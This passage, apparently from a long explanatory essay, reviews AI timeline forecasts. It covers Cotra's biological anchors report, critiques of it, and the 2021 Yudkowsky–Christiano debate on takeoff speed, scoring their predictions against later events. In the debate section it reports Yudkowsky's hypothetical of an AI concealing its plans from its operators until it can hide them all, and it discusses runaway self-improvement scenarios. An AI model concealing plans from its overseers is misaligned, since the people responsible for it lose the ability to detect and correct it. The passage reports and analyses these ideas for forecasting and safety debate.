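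Cotra called the length of an example the *effective horizon*. It is roughly how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon length her biggest uncertainty, so she split the neural-network anchor into three, with median horizons of 32 seconds, nearly nine hours and one year.

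| Anchor | Median operations with 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest saving from algorithms by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
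| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case.

The horizon is hard to estimate because training probably mixes short and long tasks. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 4.4 years if that share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%. Training takes about 150,000 times as much compute in the first case as in the second.

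### From operations to a date

Cotra gave the most weight to the medium-horizon anchor, in which one example lasts about 32,000 subjective seconds and takes 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Its median of 3 × 10³⁴ operations therefore corresponds to about 10¹⁴ examples, or one for every three parameters.

Cotra assumed that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion, and that spending would then double every two years while the price of computation halved every two and a half. At 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, the 2025 run would provide 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The requirement, which halves every two years from 2020, would by then be about 5 × 10³³, or 13 million times as many. Together, the three trends shrink this gap by a factor of about 2.6 a year. It would close in 2042, when a $350 billion training run would provide 1.5 × 10³¹ operations.

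If the requirement halves every year instead, it falls to 9 × 10³² by 2025. The gap then shrinks by a factor of 3.7 each year and closes in 2036 rather than 2042.

This example leaves out two limits in the report. Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output and capped the reductions from algorithms at the levels in the table. If both caps are hard stops, the date is about 2044 with either halving time, because algorithms can reduce the requirement only to 3 × 10³¹, and nobody can afford that much before 2044.

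Cotra did this with probability distributions for all six anchors. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarises the result as an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She also published a conservative and an aggressive version. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a review of several such forecasts, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 18% on her best guess, 2% on the conservative version and 45% on the aggressive one.

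### Where gradualism enters

In Cotra's forecast, progress depends on the price of chips, the growth of budgets and steady improvement in algorithms, rather than on a secret insight. Outsiders can at least roughly measure all three. She also considered breakthroughs that might suddenly make training feasible, but they have little effect on the result.

Cotra also used gradualism to reject low estimates. If the lifetime anchor were right, a training run costing between $30 million and $1 billion would probably have been enough to produce transformative AI in 2020, and she thought some company would already have paid for it. She added that world growth would then jump from about 3% a year to 30% without passing through the levels in between, whereas technological progress tends to be "broadly continuous". She linked to AI Impacts' page on the likelihood of a jump around AGI to support this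 last point.

Someone who expects a sudden takeoff would reject both reasons, because on that view investors do not see the threshold coming. The report is therefore not independent evidence for gradualism, though this part of the argument affects only the lowest estimates.

A smooth rise in affordable computation also does not guarantee a slow takeoff. The report forecasts when a threshold will be crossed, but the systems on either side of it could differ greatly in what they can do.

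### Growth and priors

Two other reports addressed whether very fast economic growth was plausible. In 2020 David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. Output had tended to grow faster as it became larger. When he ran the model forward, its median path reached infinity around 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run.

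Davidson followed in 2021 with a report on whether AI could push world growth above 30% a year. In many economic models, a larger population has more ideas, which raise output and allow the population to grow further. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more machines to do the work of researchers. Davidson found this plausible but far from certain, since some essential tasks might be hard to automate and hold back overall growth. Growth of 30% a year doubles output in about 2.6 years, which is faster than Christiano's four-year doubling but does not show whether a one-year doubling would follow soon after.

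In his other 2021 report, on *semi-informative priors*, Davidson estimated how likely AGI should seem to someone who knew only that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 and had not succeeded. Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in 364, and the chance of success within the next 16 years is about 4%. Davidson also counted attempts by the number of researchers and the amount of computation, rather than by years. Both were growing quickly, which raised the estimate. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives his results as 8% by 2036 and 18% to 20% by 2100. These are much lower than Cotra's, as one would expect from a method that leaves out almost everything known about AI.

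### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters that begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, when human-level AI would also arrive. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but there was still no human-level AI.

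Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He thought Moravec could extrapolate only the first, and that not knowing either of the others was enough to ruin the forecast. Cotra had replaced Moravec's single estimate with six, but Yudkowsky thought that combining invalid estimates did not produce a valid one.

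Yudkowsky compared the method to forecasting AGI from power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either turns computation into thought. He expected a skilled designer to need less computation than the brain, because neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and have to work in parallel, while a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another.

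He also cited Charles Platt's half-serious law that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, which was where Cotra had put it.

Defenders of the report replied that its median was closer to a soft upper limit than to a prediction of how people would build AGI. They argued that once somebody can afford to train an enormous network by brute force, AI will probably arrive by that route or a cheaper one. They also thought computation was a much better measure than watts, because AI had improved fairly regularly as researchers used more of it. Cotra noted that her framework implied that the systems of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which did not seem obviously wrong. In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of the dispute, Alexander was willing to let the report change his views a little if human inventions are usually within a few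 orders of magnitude of nature's in efficiency.

The upper limit holds only if training a large enough network would work at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. He mostly suspected that GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, and he was too pessimistic about that.

He was right that the comparison with biology settles very little. The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³, and even at the rate in the example above, progress by that factor takes about 31 years. But a crude estimate can still be useful, because at that rate an error of a factor of 1,000 in the requirement moves the date by only about seven years. The rate of progress can therefore matter more than the starting point.

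### The superforecasters of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute also collected forecasts of several of Cotra's inputs in a tournament it ran for 169 people between June and October 2022. Of these, 80 were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared the tournament's forecasts with Cotra's report.

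| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Required computation halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090, using Cotra's model |

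The superforecasters forecast training costs two years after Cotra did, yet by 2023 at least one training run had cost more than their figure of $35 million. The extra year in Cotra's forecast cannot explain the nearly thirtyfold difference between the two figures. Many superforecasters had started from current costs and added a modest multiplier, while Cotra had asked what a rich company would be willing to pay for a model that might transform the economy. In 2022, a fall in technology shares made her think a billion-dollar run by 2025 was a little less likely, but she also moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to 2040.

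The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but they were asked about a narrow image-recognition test, on which she also expected faster progress. They were far more sceptical of transformative AI than the 2090 date suggests. When they were asked directly, their median forecast was a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year.

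### The reassessment of 2026

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, checked the report against five more years of data. He found that Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices, and so had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which he says she expected to be about 30% a year. The actual figure was about 200%, so each year the same result needed only a third as much computation as the year before.

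Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part than on any other main component. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance had halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research suggested that she should have assumed a faster rate instead, because progress is faster on hard tasks with plenty of room for improvement. Even a 16-month halving time would have been too slow, since it amounts to an improvement of only about 70% a year.

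Computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, so effective computation grew about 10.7-fold a year. Alexander says the forecasters had expected a combined rate of 3.6-fold a year. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.6, so she may have underestimated growth by even more.

In the medium-horizon example, a threefold improvement in algorithms every year since 2020 moves the date from 2042 to 2032, but only without the cap on algorithmic savings. At that pace, the thousandfold saving that Cotra allowed by 2100 would be reached in a little over six years. Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, but for this anchor, at least, the cap would have had to change as well as the rate.

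Another explanation for the report's late dates is that it ignored how AI would speed up AI research before becoming transformative. A researcher who defended the report gave this as the main reason in the discussion of Yudkowsky's later post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added this effect, but according to Alexander it moved the median only from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030. By these figures, the growth rates mattered at least as much as the speedup.

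One critic of Alexander's essay replied that Yudkowsky had been right about the method as well as the date. A rough estimate with five steps, each wrong by a factor of two, will typically be wrong by a factor of about five, which is often good enough. But a single step with no connection to reality can spoil the whole result. The critic thought that an anchor based mostly on nematodes should have cast doubt on the process that produced the others. Alexander had already argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon one hardly changes the forecast. If so, the nematode anchor had little effect on the forecast, but the medium-horizon anchor could still be wrong. Alexander was comparing the corrected date with what forecasters expected in 2026, and nobody has yet observed how much computation transformative AI needs.

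The critic also pointed to *test-time computation*, the practice of letting an AI system compute for longer before it answers, which improved AI from 2024 without a matching increase in training. Cotra's model did not include it, and the critic saw it as the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. Alexander considered it too small to count as a new paradigm. The gain was real, but it built on the same large networks and the same companies soon adopted it, so it was a much smaller break than Yudkowsky had described. Yudkowsky was closer than Cotra on the date, but most of her error came from underestimating the steepness of a steady trend.

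## The 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

From September to November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff speed in a series of online chats. MIRI published the logs almost unedited in its *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, along with other chats about how hard alignment is. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, came out on 2 March 2022.

The argument began on 14 September, when Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay at the request of the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Christiano replied that evening. Cotra and Shulman joined the following week, and Shah and several others commented. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander found the direct debate rather disappointing, because the two men spent most of it trying to work out where they disagreed. That effort also made the logs the clearest statement of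 the split, because each man had to answer the other's arguments while Cotra and others kept restating the disagreement until both recognised it.

### Precursors and their effects

In their first exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over Christiano's premise that a slightly worse AGI would have nearly the same effects as AGI itself.

Yudkowsky argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology might not have even 10% of the effect. He knew of no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached 10% of Amazon's market value, and no cryptocurrency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled 10% as many transactions a year earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He also argued that a small gain in ability can completely change what an AI does. An AI that can hide only 95% of its plans from its operators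 will wait until it can hide all of them, because acting sooner would expose it.

Christiano thought inventions usually start with small effects and grow important as an industry develops around them. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, had to become much better before it mattered. He considered the atomic bomb the biggest exception, but still less sudden than the change Yudkowsky expected from AI. The bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He thought it would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more to become a significantly cheaper means of destruction. Christiano asked for examples other than nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that one could surely draw a graph on which even the bomb looked like business as usual.

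The aeroplane and Bitcoin each went from not working to working, but neither is a good example of a sudden effect on the world. Alexander describes cryptocurrency as still small and hard to use in 2010. Yudkowsky is right only if AI, unlike these inventions, is powerful almost as soon as it works. In a later chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained that this might happen if some algorithm can do science as well as a person without enormous computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and Bensinger did not see how the modest beginnings of other inventions bore on it. His argument is a good reason not to treat the historical pattern as a law. But nobody in the debate could show that the algorithm existed, so the pattern is still some evidence that AI would have modest beginnings too.

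### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example was human evolution. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the environment. Christiano had already answered in 2018 that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful. Alexander compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales can jump from almost nothing to millions once it creates one, but a company that cares about profit would not have forgotten.

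Yudkowsky accepted that deliberate design should change the curve somewhat, and that training neural networks had produced AI that was broader but shallower than an animal at a similar stage. But he argued that evolution shows what kinds of minds are possible. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same kind of brain could later design a nuclear plant. Selection had time to add only a limited number of genes, so he concluded that a fairly small change to an ape's brain must open up a huge range of abilities. He thought AI developers might find a similar change before weaker AI had transformed the economy.

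On 21 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed what that change had been. Christiano thought it was mostly a larger brain with more neurons. Extrapolating from the effect of brain size among humans, he put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison was fair. He asked why elephants, whose brains are three or four times as heavy as ours, weren't as intelligent as people if size was what mattered. He argued that large dinosaurs should then have become intelligent even earlier, since a bigger brain would have taken a smaller share of their energy.

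Shulman answered the point about elephants in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* by noting that they have about three times as many neurons as humans, but that 98% of these are in the cerebellum, where they seem to control the trunk. The human cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's. He also thought that animals without hands probably gain less from being clever.

Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for an innovation between dinosaurs and humans, not between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky still expected that brain algorithms had changed a good deal in the human line, but he was much surer of the earlier innovation. The next day Cotra asked why the equivalent step in AI had to lie in the future, when it might have been the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the standard method for training them.

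Her question weakens the case for a coming breakthrough, because evolution may have spent the last few million years mostly enlarging a design it already had, but it doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. Alexander compares the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans with the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. He calls the comparison forced, but if AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, that would be too quick for a four-year doubling of world output, even if AI improved smoothly.

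### A threshold for self-improvement

Christiano had written in his essay that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. Yudkowsky answered with his example of a nuclear pile, which behaves completely differently at *k* = 0.999 than at *k* = 1.001. He also noted that people had gone from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building crude AI systems in about 10,000 years, which is almost no time for evolution. By analogy, he suggested, AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in only a month.

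Christiano proposed a different measure, the time an AI would need to foom if people left it to improve itself. He guessed that this time would halve about every year. An AI that could foom in a day would then arrive about five years after one that could foom in a month, so the slower AI would already have foomed. The time would fall from two years to two hours in about thirteen halvings, or about thirteen years.

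Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra agreed that GPT-3 would never foom, however long it ran. Cotra suggested that the time an AI would need to foom starts at infinity and becomes finite at some point. Yudkowsky expected it to drop straight to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and then keep shrinking. Christiano said this was probably their main disagreement. Cotra also noticed that their views on speed overlapped, since Yudkowsky had said that AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours or in a couple of years, and Christiano expected roughly the latter.

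The arithmetic of the pile supports Christiano more than Yudkowsky's example suggests. When *k* is 1.001, each round's gain is only 0.1% larger than the last, so the gain takes 693 rounds to double. That is almost two years if a round takes a day, and less than twelve hours if it takes a minute. A sudden takeoff therefore requires not only a *k* above 1 but also very short rounds or a *k* that keeps rising fast. Yudkowsky did expect something like this, because he thought developers who saw an exciting result would give the system ten or a hundred times as much computing power.

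Alexander found the comparison confusing because an AI's improvements don't disappear the way neutrons do. He thought it clearer to ask whether each breakthrough takes more or less time than the one before. He also thought AI would probably be able to do part of AI research before it could do all of it. He suspected that interns in some laboratories do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems.

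This is close to how Christiano pictured takeoff. In the simplest version, AI would take over its own development when it could make progress about as fast as people could. Until then, each doubling of AI output might take a year. The next two might take six months and three months. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could measure the overall speed of AI progress well enough to tell when AI had reached that point. Christiano did think a hard takeoff was very likely in one case, where people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

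Yudkowsky was more confident that a threshold existed than about where it lay. In follow-up discussions, Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, compared AI progress to a slide that leads to an edge and then a fall. On the slide, an AI grows more capable as people add computation or training, and Yudkowsky had no firm view about how fast this would happen. He was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would go over the edge and improve itself to superintelligence, but he was less sure about AIs below that level. His position therefore allowed for several years of the progress Christiano expected before the fall.

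### The mainstream or a neglected corner

Christiano's argument also requires people to invest in the right technology early. Yudkowsky objected that this ruled out what the investor Peter Thiel calls *secrets*, important things that people could know but that few do. If Christiano was right, nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial path to AGI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it.

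Yudkowsky thought the world seldom worked so well. If it did, investors would have had mRNA vaccine factories ready before Covid-19. Even a well-funded field can neglect some approaches. People were spending heavily on transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and on weapons when physicists built the first nuclear pile. Even if investors put a trillion dollars into AI, little of it might go to the approach that succeeded. He accepted that AGI might come from an approach that many people were already pursuing for profit, but he wanted Christiano to explain how he could know in advance that it would.

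In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to this point, and Christiano agreed that his view depended on something like it. He didn't think the decisive method had to be the most profitable one at the time, since investors would also fund promising methods. But he expected far more people to be working on that method than were working on language models in 2021, when the language-model field was still 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry. He saw large jumps mainly in areas where few people worked, and slow, steady progress in crowded ones such as translation, image recognition and self-driving cars.

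Yudkowsky replied with an analogy. Humans could not outrun cheetahs until they built vehicles, very late in their history. An investor who cared only about speed would have funded better muscles and tendons, or copied falcons, and ignored humans until it was too late. Companies might likewise invest in profitable robots while early AGI was still worse at every job they paid for.

Christiano thought the story left out the most important job, helping with research and design. Early AGI might make a poor factory robot and still help the engineers who design robots, and nothing in the evolution of cheetahs corresponds to that. He expected even a mediocre AGI to be enormously valuable for speeding up research, especially AI research, and to attract investment for that reason. Yudkowsky thought that by the time AI could replace the designers, the world would have ended or be about to end. So this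 disagreement depended on the earlier one about how long AI would remain mediocre.

They also disagreed about whether the mainstream methods of 2021 were enough to reach human-level AI. Christiano did not think GPT-3 lacked a "core of generality", and expected larger networks with modest changes to get there gradually. Yudkowsky expected that at least one big design change would be needed first. To make this testable, Christiano named possible changes and Yudkowsky classed them as large or small. By Yudkowsky's standard, researchers were already making large changes more than once a year, usually for small benefits. Christiano suggested that they really disagreed about whether new designs would keep AI on the existing trend or push it far above that trend.

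### EfficientZero

On 3 November, Yudkowsky found a result that he thought might falsify Christiano's view outright. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, could reportedly learn Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. DeepMind had trained its program MuZero on 200 million frames, 2,000 times as many, but MuZero seemed to reach a higher final level, so the two figures were not directly comparable. Yudkowsky thought the result especially important because he considered programs of this kind the most promising route to AGI.

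Shah pointed out that EfficientZero's scores were only 2.7 to 2.8 times as high as the previous best on the same test. Yudkowsky replied that the right measure was how many frames the older method would need to catch up, not the scores. The independent writer Gwern Branwen estimated that it would need about four times as many. Christiano then guessed that the field had improved fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and fourfold in the year after, in which case a fourfold gain was not unusual.

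He also explained why the gain might have been easy. SPR, a program from a small academic group, had been better than MuZero at learning from so little data. SPR learned to predict its own internal description of the next frame, which gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step. MuZero learned mainly from rewards, but planned ahead by searching through possible moves. EfficientZero combined SPR's method of prediction with MuZero's search. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, thought the idea was so obvious that she asked a friend at DeepMind why the company hadn't tried it. The friend said DeepMind had tried it, before the company was focusing on learning from little data, and that it hadn't helped with their work at the time.

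Ngo saw a problem for Christiano in this explanation, because it didn't account for why DeepMind would leave such an easy gain to others if it believed that efficient learning and Atari games were on the path to AGI. Christiano doubted that DeepMind cared much about this particular test. Yudkowsky answered that the work leading to AGI might be just as neglected. Christiano thought EfficientZero's research area was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be.

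Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked why the discussion hadn't stopped once the estimate fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have. He had first thought the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold, and he considered a fourfold gain over two years ordinary for software. He thought a tenfold gain could lead to the kind of jump he had in mind, but that it was more likely to come from a modest-looking innovation that made some crucial step possible for the first time.

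By late November DeepMind had published similar results, and Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", meaning that the outcome was somewhat more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. They agreed that the point was small and that nobody had measured the gain properly. Yudkowsky added that even in a world of sudden jumps, most weeks would be uneventful. If Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance to a big jump in each case like this and Christiano gave 10%, an uneventful result would favour Christiano by a factor of only 1.125, while a jump would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of two. It would take about six uneventful results to cancel one jump, so they would have needed to assign probabilities to many cases in advance to learn much.

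### What Yudkowsky conceded about 2008

Yudkowsky said several times in these chats that he had been wrong in his debate with Hanson, but in the opposite direction from what Hanson argued. He told Tallinn that deep learning in the 2010s had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had suggested in 2008. In November he added that arguing with Hanson had made him "much too conservative" about timelines and how early AI would generalise.

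This concession is about when broad abilities appear and how simple a system can have them. Yudkowsky did not concede that progress had been gradual, or that many projects would share the lead. Yudkowsky's error also doesn't clearly count against Christiano, since systems such as GPT-3 became more general because people paid for larger training runs, before any AI was rewriting itself. In the log of their discussion, Ngo told Yudkowsky that Christiano had a strong case for expecting substantial progress before self-improvement took over. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't remember Christiano's arguments shifting his view at all, although AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, had shifted it.

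Yudkowsky made some concessions elsewhere. Ngo asked whether GPT-3's ability to memorise shallow patterns was evidence for Christiano's view. Ngo and Yudkowsky both thought it was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, which Yudkowsky considered close to Christiano's. Yudkowsky also accepted that many of the interesting recent results came from projects using huge amounts of computation, which was much less true in 2008. He still thought a small team might overtake the large laboratories, but no longer considered this the most likely outcome.

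Yudkowsky suggested that events had proved him right. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's views, as far as one could derive predictions about 2015 to 2020 from them, had been "much more wrong than right".

### Regulation and the economy

Yudkowsky thought world output would stay on trend until AI suddenly killed everyone. He expected this partly because governments and institutions would keep AI out of most of the economy. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it took far longer. An AI that could design houses would not make it legal to build them. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car but not get approval before the world ended.

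Christiano and Cotra thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. They expected early growth to come from factories, computer chips, solar panels, logistics and research, most of which need little approval from regulators. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its own chips. Christiano also thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build things.

Shulman went through the American economy sector by sector. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and the law already allowed robotic factories. Finance was worth more than a trillion, with room for AI in sales and management. Software was worth nearly half a trillion, and almost nobody regulated how companies wrote it. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and serve many more clients. He thought very capable chatbots alone could more than double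 output, even after allowing for the sectors they could not improve.

Yudkowsky called this an "optimistic recipe" with no disasters in it. He argued that the same reasoning, applied in early 2020, would have predicted that some country would let companies sell Covid vaccines long before American regulators approved them. Shulman replied that pharmaceuticals were in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy. He added that past growth figures already reflected the usual amount of human error, and that AI would still have a very large effect if such error reduced it to a similar degree.

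Shulman's argument is stronger on regulation, because Yudkowsky's examples come mostly from housing, medicine and transport. But even if AI were legal to use, it could have too little time to affect output. Shulman expected an intelligence explosion less than a year after broadly human-level AGI. He differed from Yudkowsky mainly in expecting weaker systems to produce a great deal of economic value before then.

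Yudkowsky's view of regulation also made the dispute harder to test. Christiano had hoped to use revenue as a general measure of whether an AI mattered. By the end of their first evening, he understood that Yudkowsky did not expect a hugely profitable AI to come out of nowhere, even if a world-ending one could. Shah concluded that the two men agreed about almost everything that would happen before the jump Yudkowsky expected, so they could hardly make a bet that would pay out before then.

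## What the two sides predicted in 2021 and how it came out

Yudkowsky and Christiano never agreed on a bet about takeoff itself, but in autumn 2021 they discussed at length what AI and the economy would do before takeoff. Most of the definite forecasts are Christiano's. Yudkowsky thought the future was mostly hard to predict, so he tended to say what would not surprise him, which is harder to score.

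| Who | Forecast in 2021 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Coding assistants start out weak and become steadily more useful | They went from suggesting lines of code to finishing day-long tasks | Right about the direction |
| Christiano | Revenue from a tool like Codex starts below $10 million a year and doubles yearly | One tool passed $1 billion a year in 2025 | Far too low |
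| Christiano | AI investment and revenue grow to hundreds of billions of dollars or more before the end | Investment has done so; revenue has passed $100 billion | Right so far |
| Christiano | Nvidia loses its large markup | Its profit margin rose | Wrong |
| Christiano | World output grows 10% in some year before the end | Not yet | Open |
| Yudkowsky | World output stays on trend until the end | Growth is still about 3% a year | Right so far, but Christiano's view allows it too |
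| Yudkowsky | Coding tools might stagnate for five years, or leap ahead within two | They spread widely in about four | Too broad to score |
| Yudkowsky | Regulation blocks broad economic gains | No broad gains yet, but AI firms sell freely in many industries | Undecided |

### Coding tools

In September Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex, a language model for writing code that OpenAI had released that summer. Yudkowsky thought it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that it was a far better demonstration than anything before it, but considered it still almost useless. He thought the size of a jump depends mainly on whether somebody builds the first version of a technology before or after the point where it would be a very big deal, and that Codex had come somewhat before that point. He was right about Codex, since coding tools became important to the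 industry only after several more years of improvement.

Christiano was much less accurate about revenue. If revenue starts at $10 million in 2021 and doubles every year, it reaches $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. That one product's rate is about six times his figure for 2025. Revenue would have to more than triple every year to grow from $10 million to $1 billion in four years.

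Yudkowsky suggested he might bet against Christiano's forecast by taking "literally anything else but that." He would have won, but he would also have won if Codex had failed completely. Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would be over or under some figure, because only a big jump in value would surprise him. If that figure had been his own forecast, he would have lost that bet too.

They also considered a bet that Christiano would win if income rose smoothly and Yudkowsky would win if it rose more abruptly. Each saw a way the bet could be unfair. Christiano pointed out that programmers might take years to adopt a tool whose abilities had jumped. Yudkowsky expected competition to keep the companies' earnings well below the value of what they sold. The result would also have depended on whether they measured one product or the whole industry. Claude Code's revenue rose from almost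 nothing to $1 billion within a year, but other companies already sold similar tools, so the industry's revenue rose more evenly.

### Investment, Nvidia and the wider economy

Christiano's predictions about investment were more accurate. In 2021 he estimated that spending was around $10 billion a year on AI research and around $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected something more like trillions by the time AI began causing drastic change. He thought AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year if technology companies just redirected their existing research spending. Yudkowsky said that trillions of dollars of investment sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought this would happen only if someone found a way to make huge profits from AI that regulators could not effectively stop, as had happened with Bitcoin.

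Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital equipment in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. Benjamin Todd's review of 18 months of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That revenue is still short of trillions, but it came from ordinary products and grew over several years. Christiano had said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. The four companies' capital spending in 2025 was less than double the 2024 figure.

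Yudkowsky also deserves some credit for saying that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as coding tools or AI companions. Coding tools did produce one of the fastest rises in income.

Christiano's clearest miss was on Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. He thought it sold them at about ten times their cost, and he expected competitors such as Google to erode this markup. He also predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and was willing to use the chip manufacturer TSMC as the comparison. Nvidia's gross margin rose from 62% of revenue in the year to January 2021 to 75% in the year to January 2025. By the end of 2025 its shares had risen roughly eightfold since the conversation, and TSMC's about two and a half times. Yudkowsky had remarked that such a markup didn't seem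 to fit Christiano's view of the world as competitive, but he made no forecast of his own. The miss matters for takeoff because Nvidia kept its advantage for years in an industry with plenty of money and motivated rivals.

World output has been the least useful measure for distinguishing the two views. Yudkowsky expected it to stay on trend until the world ended. Christiano thought a year of 10% growth was very likely before then, though perhaps too late to settle a bet. They sensibly agreed not to count a recovery from the pandemic, since output grew about 6% in 2021 after shrinking in 2020. The International Monetary Fund estimates that it grew a little over 3% a year in 2024 and 2025. Regulation may be holding AI back, but a simpler explanation is that AI is still a small part of the world economy. Revenue of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, so AI could become several times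 larger without visibly changing the total.

In November Christiano and Yudkowsky tried forecasting 2024. Christiano's median forecast was that live translation would be about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing as fast as possible, but would not yet be a standard part of video calls. This was close to what happened. Google, for example, began adding speech translation to its video calls in 2025. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3 already understood language well enough to translate very well, if someone could work out how to use that knowledge. Christiano expected Google to get there in a boring way, by training a big language model and refining it on translation. General language models did become good translators, so both were roughly right about the method. Christiano also gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having full self-driving by 2024, which it did not achieve.

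### The Olympiad bet

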